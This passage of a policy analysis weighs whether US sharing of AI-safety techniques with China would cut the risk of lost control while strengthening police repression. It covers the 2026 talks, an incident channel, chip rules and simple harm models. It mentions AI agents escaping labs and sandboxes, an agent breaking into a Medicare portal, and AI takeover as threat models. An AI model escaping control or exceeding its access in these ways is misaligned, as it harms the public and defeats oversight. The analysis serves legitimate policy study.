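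Publishing a standard for everyone avoids secret deals and lets critics of the Chinese government study it too. But publication also helps governments that have fewer AI researchers than China and so are less likely to develop the methods themselves. Ball and Hackemann cite reports that Vietnam, Russia, Belarus and Iran, among others, have tried to influence AI models politically or build their own. For countries like these, the argument that they would get the methods anyway is a weaker justification for sharing.

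A shared standard can at least be narrow. It could require an agent to halt on command and stay within a stated list of computer systems, without mentioning content, but it could not limit what each government added at home. Sheehan describes how China built its system of registering and testing AI models largely to protect its control of information, and later used it for companion chatbots and the first safeguards on agents. The same officials would probably implement a shared standard for agents, and they could add political requirements to the Chinese version, as they did with the rules for chatbots.

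## The American–Chinese talks on AI in 2026

The American and Chinese governments spent much of 2026 arranging to talk about AI safety. By early December they had agreed to hold a dialogue and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents, but neither had announced sharing any safety technique. The talks had probably not yet helped the Chinese police. Officials were already deciding who takes part and what counts as a safety problem, and those decisions will matter if the governments start sharing techniques.

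### From Beijing to Washington

The talks grew out of a summit in Beijing in May between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. A month earlier Anthropic had released Mythos, a model whose skill at cyberattacks worried officials in both countries. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), the two governments agreed after the summit to a new round of talks on AI safety but gave few details. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) is more cautious, reporting that the leaders discussed a dialogue in May but did not formalise it. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

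The first session took place in New York on 20 September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work. China's commerce ministry later said that the AI dialogue had been part of the countries' regular economic and trade consultations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports.

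So the talks on AI safety began with the officials who negotiate tariffs. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) lists looser controls on American chips among Xi's main requests that week. Several supporters of cooperation had warned against bargaining over safety, but such bargaining is hard to avoid when the same people are discussing trade at the same meeting.

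Xi then made a state visit to Washington. Hours before he and Trump held talks on 24 September, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). According to the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the talks, quoted at length in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Trump said that AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should cooperate more on it. The White House had not published its own account by the next morning, so the only early record of Trump's private remarks came from the Chinese government.

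The two governments announced the dialogue and the incident channel on 25 and 26 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the Americans wrote "SI", for "super intelligence", where the Chinese wrote "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports a White House statement that the leaders had agreed on the American term, but the Chinese announcement doesn't use it. "Superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than any human, and the agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal was far less capable than that. The difference in wording may be harmless, because Trump uses the term for all AI. But neither announcement defines an "incident", so the two governments may disagree about when to use the channel.

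### The meeting in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. It was their third meeting of the year. Xi said that the two countries should guard together against AI's safety risks and make sure it "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xinhua reports this as Xi's view rather than as an agreement between the two men.

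Trump told reporters that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). He also warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation*, 2026). The governments had scheduled the next round of their AI dialogue for November, but it is unclear whether officials held it.

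The most specific claim came from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed on limits for military AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention such an agreement, and Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) reports that it appeared in no written statement released after the talks. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

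Bessent also described the limit both as humans taking part in "any military decisions that SI makes" and as AI not acting alone in "major military actions". A drone that fired on a patrol boat by itself would break the first rule but perhaps not the second.

Both versions would restrain machines much more than they would restrain a ruler. In 1989 the order to send the 38th Group Army into Beijing went through General Xu Qinxian, who objected. If a future Chinese leader gave the same order directly to armed robots, the leader's own involvement would satisfy the agreement, but no one could refuse the order. Bessent spoke only of military action, so the agreement may not cover police robots.

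### What Chinese officials mean by safety and human control

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". In Xinhua's English report, Xi warned in Shenzhen about the "safety risks" of AI, while Thorbecke quotes the same remark as a warning about "security risks". American specialists often treat safety, which covers accidents and runaway systems, as a separate subject from security, which covers spies, thieves and enemies. A Chinese official who says *anquan* can mean all of these, as well as threats to the Party's rule.

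China's 2023 rules for chatbots and its 2025 national standard covered political content. According to Thorbecke, the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, a policy document from September 2026, explicitly adds the risk of losing control of AI. For a Chinese company, a safe model is therefore one that stays under its operators' control and does not threaten political stability.

The word "misuse" has the same problem. In September Xi proposed that the two countries "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". Americans might think of someone using a chatbot to design a pathogen, but the Chinese internet regulator's 2025 campaign against misuse also covered political content. An American official who agreed to help prevent misuse without defining it would be agreeing to two very different things.

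The phrase "human control" sounds more precise, and it is popular with people who otherwise disagree. Roytburg points out that Xi's words in Washington closely matched what speakers, including the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, had told the United Nations Security Council the day before. None of this wording specifies which humans should be in control, and in China the people in control answer to the Party.

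Critics conclude that the Party puts its own security first. Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, calls the Chinese government "notoriously obsessed with control". She adds that its officials dismiss talk of human extinction as American fearmongering but have little reason to tolerate autonomous machines that threaten "the party's grip". This makes her optimistic, because she thinks a government that fears for its own power will take runaway AI seriously. That fear also gives the government a reason to want AI that obeys the police.

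Chinese experts describe a shared interest instead. Sun Chenghao, who studies international security at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that a notification system only requires the two governments to admit that they have the same vulnerabilities, not to trust each other first. Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, has said that self-improving AI systems will require international cooperation to protect "all the world". Wang Ruomeng, of China's state planning commission, has said that no country can deal with AI safety alone.

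These accounts are compatible, because an AI agent that escaped from a Chinese laboratory could threaten the Party as well as Americans, while a chatbot that describes the Tiananmen killings threatens only the Party. American and Chinese officials could cooperate against escaping agents without agreeing on what chatbots may say, provided they specified in writing which problem their cooperation covered.

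Chinese companies have recently done more about the dangers that their AI poses to foreigners as well as to China. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026, which found that only 3.6%, or about 31, came with a published safety report. Since then, Tencent has published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that includes outside tests for the most serious risks. DeepSeek has paid an outside group to assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control, and Moonshot has reduced the hacking ability of its newest Kimi model. The companies may have done this to reassure customers or regulators, but it is not censorship. It also makes American help less important, both for keeping Chinese AI safe and for any repression that the help might make easier.

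### Has anyone raised repression?

Neither government mentioned censorship, surveillance or policing when it announced the dialogue and the incident channel. The American side's public arguments were mostly about theft and rivalry. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training on their output, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called the accusation "groundless". After Shenzhen, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

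Supporters also argued that the talks would serve American security. Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, said at an event in July that talking to Chinese officials shows Americans where China is going with AI. She also mentioned understanding China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. Such remarks would probably make Chinese officials less willing to speak freely.

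In October several specialists discussed the dialogue at the Brookings Institution. According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed starting with limited information about incidents, some of it already public. Matt Sheehan, who had suggested comparing a technique's effects on safety and capability, wanted technical exchanges on testing for loss of control. The report doesn't mention repression, but China Daily belongs to the Chinese state and would have had reason to omit any remark about it.

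Members of Congress and human rights groups have criticised Chinese surveillance for years, and some of them may have objected to the talks for the same reason. Any such objections did not visibly affect the announcements. Similarly, when the United States decided to tell the Soviet Union about nuclear locks, the recorded objections were about readiness and alerts, not repression.

Policing was discussed in Shenzhen separately from AI. Xinhua reports that Xi praised American–Chinese cooperation against drugs and online fraud, and on returning illegal immigrants, and said it could go deeper. The Shanghai police want an AI agent to investigate fraud. American and Chinese investigators who already work together on fraud might one day compare their AI tools, and a technique could then reach the Chinese police before any AI safety official had considered it. Neither government has announced plans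 for this, but an American review of what to share should cover police cooperation as well as the AI dialogue.

### A chip rule on the same day

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres. Its rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026), in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*. Bessent said that the most advanced chip China could still buy under licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them.

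The United States is therefore trying to make Chinese AI less capable while discussing how to keep it under control. For the Americans, these aims are consistent, since a weaker model can do less damage whether it escapes control or follows orders. Chinese officials are likely to be suspicious. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told Lim and Kok that China sees the Americans' "zero sum" thinking as the main problem. At the Security Council, Pakistan's foreign minister warned that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology".

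That suspicion could weaken the incident channel. A full accident report shows what a model can do, and a Chinese company might fear that filing one would lead to tighter chip controls. It would then have a reason to report less or report later.

The rule's effect on repression is probably small at first. Chinese police were using facial recognition long before the rule existed, and they are unlikely to send their files to rented computers abroad. A lasting shortage of chips could limit how many AI agents they run, because an agent that reads every case file needs a lot of computing power. But the government could give the police first claim on its chips.

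### What an incident channel gives a police state

An incident channel is for sharing information about particular events. Before the Washington summit, economic officials had discussed sharing information on AI risks and early warnings of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Sun proposes adding named contacts, a common way of classifying incidents, and emergency procedures. If a Chinese AI agent broke into an American hospital's computers, Chinese officials could use the channel to explain that it was an accident, describe how to recognise the agent, and say whether they had stopped it. None of this would help anyone censor chatbots or find protesters.

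A careless report could still do harm. If American officials described an unpatched software flaw that an AI agent had used, Chinese security services could use it to break into the phones of dissidents abroad. The report could describe the damage at once and leave out how to exploit the flaw until it was fixed. Requests for information also need limits, because Chinese officials might call a flood of AI-made videos mocking Xi an incident and ask an American company who had made them.

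The channel is much less useful to a police state than a transfer of methods would be, because the Americans can withhold details or stop answering but could not take back a method they had shared.

The channel may not add much safety either. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. A government can also pass on only what it knows. OpenAI took almost eight weeks to document the Medicare breach, and a channel between Washington and Beijing would have carried no warning of it during that time. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, doubts that the two governments will use the channel effectively, and Lim and Kok note that it does not include private companies.

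Sheehan's technical exchanges could prevent more accidents. At Brookings he asked how to build sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test AI, that models can't escape. If American engineers shared an answer with China, they would be transferring a technical method, which nothing the two governments have announced would do. This method would help the Chinese police less than most, because a sandbox doesn't make an agent better at finding people, though it could make the police more willing to try agents they don't yet trust.

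## Weighing a lower risk of lost control against stronger repression

Helping a rival autocracy control its AI may protect people in other countries from accidents, but it may also improve the tools of the autocracy's police and censors. Anyone deciding whether to help has to compare these two effects. American officials apparently never made such a comparison for nuclear locks.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks

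A permissive action link mainly prevents unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon (negative control), and no ruler uses nuclear weapons to police citizens. Methods for controlling AI can also help ensure that it carries out authorized orders (positive control), and officials use AI within their own country every day.

A lock on a weapon might matter once in several decades, during a mutiny or a crisis, but a chatbot trained to avoid discussing the Tiananmen killings helps the ruler whenever somebody asks about them. Engineers can also take a training method from a customer-service bot and use it on an AI agent that works for the police, whereas a lock stays on one weapon.

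The comparison between nuclear weapons and AI still holds in two ways. First, tighter control strengthens central command, because decisions move from subordinates to whoever holds the nuclear codes or writes the AI's instructions. Second, owners are tempted to use more of a system when it is safer. With nuclear weapons, they put more of them on alert, which endangered foreigners but made no difference to dissidents. With AI, the extra use may itself be repression if the new systems go to the police.

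### A simple model with invented numbers

The danger to outsiders depends on how much AI the rival uses and how likely it is to escape control:

danger = deployment × chance of lost control per unit of deployment

Foreign help lowers the chance that a rival loses control of its AI, but may also lead the rival to deploy more of it. Suppose a rival has one unit of AI in use, with a 2% chance of a serious loss of control, and foreign advice cuts that chance to 1% per unit. (These figures, like all the others in the model, are invented.) If the rival then deploys 50% more AI, the danger falls from 2% to 1.5%. If it doubles its deployment, the danger returns to 2%, and if it deploys even more, outsiders are worse off than before.

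Comparing this with repression requires a common measure of harm. If lost control does 100 units of harm, lowering its probability from 2% to 1.5% prevents an expected 0.5 units. If complete repression, in which the ruler can stop all opposition, does 10 units of harm, then help that moves repression five percentage points closer to complete, say from 60% to 65%, adds 0.5 units and cancels the gain.

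In general, the rise in repression that cancels the gain is the fall in danger multiplied by the ratio of the two costs. With the same fall of half a percentage point, other costs give very different answers:

| Cost of lost control | Cost of complete repression | Rise in repression that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 50 points |
| 100 | 10 | 5 points |
| 20 | 10 | 1 point |
| 100 | 100 | 0.5 points |

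An accident report is of almost no use to the police, so all of these values favour sharing it. The ratio matters for techniques that substantially help both safety and repression, such as a general method for making models follow instructions. A five-point rise is plausible for those techniques. Beraja and colleagues found that face recognition weakened the effect of protest-friendly weather on unrest by about a quarter, although that is a narrower measure than repression as a whole.

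The effects also depend on who adopts the extra AI. Adoption by hospitals and ports raises the danger to outsiders but may change little for dissidents, while adoption by the police raises both harms. An official using the model would therefore want to know who in the rival country is holding back from AI because they don't trust it.

### When a safeguard leads to more use

*Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows how extra use could cancel a safeguard completely. In its model, other people do an amount of safety work S, and then a developer chooses C, which measures how capable its AI is and how widely people use it. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S), so more AI lowers it and more safety work raises it. If there is no catastrophe, the developer gets a benefit of C + k, where k is how much better the developer considers a world without AI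 than a catastrophe. The developer does best by choosing

C = S − k

or no AI at all, if that number is negative.

If k is 1, a developer with two units of safety work chooses C = 1 and has a 61% chance of avoiding catastrophe. With four units, it chooses C = 3 and the chance falls to 47%. The developer still prefers the second outcome because the benefits of the extra AI outweigh the extra risk. If k is 0, the chance is about 37% however much safety work anyone does.

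In the model, the benefits of more AI never level off, which makes the results more extreme. One reader objected that the effect occurs only if developers are holding back a lot for safety, and saw little sign of that. The essay's author agreed that safety concerns were barely limiting AI at the time, but thought this could well change once systems offered enormous benefits along with large risks.

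Police forces do limit their use of AI in some ways. Shanghai's police, for example, plan to leave arrests to officers. If better control methods persuaded them to automate arrest decisions too, outsiders would gain less safety than they had hoped for, and people in Shanghai would lose the chance that an officer might refuse to arrest them.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model rivalry between states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022). They find that when competitors are not using the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer leads to more use, which offsets some of the benefit or even reverses it. Help should therefore improve safety most when the rival is already taking the risk, because it has little caution left to give up. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* adds that this effect, known as risk compensation, can happen without competition but that competition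 often makes it larger. An army facing a foreign enemy may give up its caution sooner than a police force, which has no competitor at home.

### "They would get it anyway"

If Chinese engineers would eventually find a control method themselves, that reduces the benefit of sharing it as well as the harm. If they would find it in two years, sharing it now brings two years of extra safety and two years of extra repression. If they would find it in six months, sharing it brings a quarter as much of each.

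Suppose the safety gain is worth 0.5 units a year and the extra repression does 0.3 units of harm a year. Sharing the technique two years before the rival would have discovered it then has a net benefit of 0.4, and sharing it six months before has a net benefit of 0.1. If the extra repression does 0.7 units of harm a year instead, sharing has net losses of 0.4 and 0.1. The sooner the rival would have discovered the technique, the less the decision matters, but a decision that is harmful on balance remains so. A supporter who dismisses the harm because the rival would get the technique anyway has to dismiss the benefit too.

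Timing can determine whether the lower risk of lost control outweighs the stronger repression, because the danger varies from year to year. If the rival will start using highly autonomous agents next year and would need another year to work out how to contain them, help now would cover the most dangerous period. If those agents are ten years away, the rival will have its own method before it needs one, but its police could use a shared one in the meantime. A technique that reaches the police just before a wave of protests may save a government that would otherwise have fallen, even if the police would have had it a year later anyway.

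A rival may also discover a technique's repressive use before its protective one. Chinese companies, for example, seem to have worked harder on political refusals than on reliable shutdown. A foreign method for reliable shutdown could therefore speed up their safety work more than repression, as long as it did not make the model more obedient in general.

The argument is weakest for methods that nobody has invented yet, since the rival may not get them without help. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a country may have reason not to pursue a research project, even alone, if it could advance dangerous capabilities. The same could be true of research whose main result would be an AI that never refuses an order.

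### Could lasting tyranny be as bad as extinction?

People disagree widely about the size of the harms in the model, partly because they have different kinds of tyranny in mind. The economist Bryan Caplan considered the worst kind, totalitarianism that never ends, in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He noted that totalitarianism would probably not kill everyone, since even in Cambodia about 75% of the population survived three years of Khmer Rouge rule. But he thought an eternity of it might be worse than extinction.

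Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next 1,000 years and last at least 1,000 more. He admitted that this involved guesswork. His estimate fell to 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not decrease in that time, and rose to 25% if only one country remained.

These figures suggest that the survival of free countries matters far more than the efficiency of one country's police. Caplan argued that totalitarian ideologies are hard to sustain while freer societies are visibly richer and less brutal. On this view, helping the Chinese police would do serious harm in China but contribute little to a permanent world tyranny.

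Caplan also worried about technologies that would remove the weaknesses of past dictatorships. Brain scans might expose secret sceptics before they rose through the party, and longer lives for leaders might postpone the problem of succession. Obedient AI enforcers seem to be another such technology. But they would not solve the problem of succession by themselves, because if they obeyed whoever held the top office, they would also obey a reformer who wanted to relax the dictatorship, as Khrushchev did after Stalin.

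The philosopher Toby Ord set a stricter test in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, which 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* quotes. Ord counts a dystopia as an existential catastrophe if it closes off almost all of humanity's potential for a worthy future, even if the regime eventually ends. If that potential is still intact after the regime ends, he calls the period a "dark age". He thought AI could make regimes far more stable by automating detailed surveillance, but that the internet and encrypted messages also helped people rebel.

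Even several more decades of harsh repression in China would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe by Ord's test. Someone worried about lasting tyranny should therefore estimate how much a technique raises the chance of such tyranny, separately from how much it improves ordinary policing. If lasting tyranny does 100 units of harm, as much as lost control, raising its chance by half a percentage point would cancel the model's gain of 0.5 units, while raising it by a hundredth of a point would offset only 0.01 units.

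80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, thinks the risk of perpetual totalitarianism is much lower than Caplan's 5%. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that such a regime would have to dominate a large part of the world and then entrench itself. Caplan wrote on his Econlib blog in 2008 that readers who feared for their own future because of his chapter were taking him too seriously, and that he hadn't lost any sleep over it himself.

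### Why some people put lost control first

The case for putting lost control first is that it could be permanent and could harm everyone, including the people the police now watch. Past tyrannies have ended, and the survivors could rebuild, but humanity might not recover from an AI that took over or killed most people. If lost control does 1,000 units of harm rather than 100, repression would have to rise by 50 points to cancel the modest gain in the model.

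Caplan accepted that if humanity is doomed without decisive action, a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil. But he added that problems have often seemed worse at the time than they turned out to be. He feared that exaggerated warnings of doom would justify a world government that later became totalitarian. An American–Chinese channel for reporting AI incidents is far from a world government, but his warning applies to anyone who treats the danger of AI as a reason to ignore other harms.

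Much depends on what "lost control" means. If a shared technique mainly prevents minor incidents like the Medicare breach, then 100 units greatly overstates the harm, and a small increase in repression could outweigh the benefit. A supporter who appeals to human extinction needs to explain how the technique would reduce that risk.

Outsiders can influence only part of the risk of lost control. In his November essay, Amodei writes that the chance of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back. Foreign experts could teach a Chinese laboratory about training and inspection, but the decision to hold a model back would remain with the company and the Chinese government, which might be in a hurry.

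### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

The American company Anthropic hopes to reduce both harms by keeping the United States ahead. Its essay *2028*, published in May 2026, sets out two scenarios. In the first, the US government has tightened its controls on chips and stopped Chinese laboratories from copying American models by training on their output. American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead, and democracies set the rules for it. In the second, Chinese AI is only a few months behind, and the best models make large-scale automated repression possible.

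Like Forethought, Anthropic warns that powerful AI may free rulers from depending on human enforcers. It argues that a close race would make AI less safe, because companies would release models sooner and governments would hesitate to regulate them. It supports safety discussions with Chinese experts and thinks these would go best if the United States had a large lead. But it does not address whether safety techniques shared in those discussions could help the AI that would replace human enforcers.

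In the model, chip controls reduce deployment, whereas safety help reduces the chance that each unit deployed goes wrong. Less deployment could reduce both the danger to outsiders and the repression. This makes Anthropic's approach attractive to anyone who cares about both, provided that Chinese developers don't respond by taking more risks with the chips they have.

China's leaders might take more risks with AI if they are behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were behind in a simplified race chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead. Participants were also more likely to keep choosing it after both sides had done so. Volunteers in an experiment are a weak guide to the Chinese leadership, but Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model of rival states gives a similar result in some conditions. When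 the two states are highly hostile and the weaker one is fairly close behind, it cuts corners to gain an advantage, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. When the weaker state is not very capable, it does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. So a moderate American lead might be worse than parity, while a very large one might be safe. Nobody knows whether a lead of 12 to 24 months would be moderate or very large in this sense.

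Jeffrey Ding, who studied the sharing of nuclear locks, rejects much of the essay in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his ChinAI newsletter. He objects that Anthropic offers only two futures, and calls it "a big leap" from China keeping pace in AI to entrenched repression around the world. He compares that reasoning to the earlier belief that the internet would spread democracy. He also doubts that a large American lead would necessarily be safer, and says tighter chip controls will undermine the safety cooperation Anthropic says it wants.

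Ding thinks that AI will take much longer to change armies and economies than Anthropic expects. Electricity took decades to transform militaries because organisations had to change how they worked. This is a good reason to doubt that a new model will transform the Chinese police within weeks. But Hangzhou added DeepSeek's R1 model to its City Brain only a month after the model's release. Repression can also get worse in China without spreading around the world, so Ding's objection to the global scenario does not rule out the domestic harm.

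Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies and would benefit from the restrictions it proposes, which is a reason to check its claims but doesn't make them false. By September, its chief executive, Amodei, had shifted his emphasis, arguing that developers must slow improvements to their models so that work on the risks can keep up. He still warned that refusing to build AI could leave it to authoritarian powers. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks why anyone should assume that Americans would still control an AI powerful enough to make their lead decisive.

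### Would Chinese control be much worse?

Others question the assumption that AI would be much worse in Chinese hands than in American hands. *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, an online post by someone who is neither American nor Chinese, asks for a justification. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people.) The author wonders what either government's AI would do for a foreigner, and considers China's leaders more intelligent than America's.

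Some replies defend the American side. They argue that the United States has courts, a free press and elections, so its people have some chance of correcting a government that misuses AI. They add that the Chinese government is more secretive and has built a police state in Xinjiang. In China's favor, one reply predicts that it would share the wealth from AI more fairly, but another answers that Xi opposes generous welfare. Several replies express distrust of the leaders of both countries.

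One reply is that, whichever country has the better leaders, American laboratories are more likely than Chinese ones to produce an AI that anyone can control, because far more people there work on the problem. If that is true, it strengthens the case for sharing safety techniques with China. Another reply is that people rarely face a choice between American and Chinese AI. More often they can influence only whether China gets AGI three to six months after the United States or six to twelve months after.

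These doubts matter to whether the United States should try to stay ahead, but much less to whether it should share a technique that helps the Chinese police. The choice about sharing is between the same Chinese government with the technique and without it, so even someone who distrusts both governments equally should count the extra arrests against sharing it.

### Who bears each harm

Lost control of a Chinese AI could hurt people in any country, including China, and the ruler might lose his power. But stronger repression would fall almost entirely on people in China, especially dissidents and minorities such as the Uyghurs.

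Adding up harms and benefits hides this. Suppose a technique improves safety by 0.5 units, spread evenly over the world's population, and raises the effectiveness of repression by three points, which does 0.3 units of harm. The net gain is 0.2 units. But about one person in six lives in China, so people there receive only 0.08 units of the safety gain while bearing all the harm from repression. They lose about 0.22 units, and everyone else gains 0.42.

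The people harmed by stronger repression did not consent to this tradeoff. American officials answer to American voters, and Chinese officials do not have to win a free election. A Uyghur detained because of a more reliable police system would lose his freedom for the safety of people abroad who never asked him. He did not consent to the risk of lost control either, and he might well accept some increase in surveillance to avoid a catastrophe that could kill his family. He would have much less reason to accept it to reduce break-ins at a foreign government's website.

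The United States would also bear a different kind of responsibility for each harm. If Chinese police used an American method to find a strike organiser, Americans would have contributed to the arrest. They might regret not having helped a Chinese laboratory that lost control of its AI, but the laboratory would have caused the accident. Someone who thinks governments have a stronger duty to avoid contributing to harm than to prevent it should give repression more weight than it has in the model. There are limits to that extra weight, because refusing to help prevent a very large catastrophe would be hard to defend to its victims, many of whom would be Chinese.

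Americans cannot hold a free vote in China on whether to share a technique, but they could ask people who have left. Former detainees from Xinjiang, exiled labour organisers and former Chinese censors know how the police and censors work, and some know where those systems failed. They could tell American officials whether a more reliable system would have caught them, though they can't consent on behalf of people still in China.
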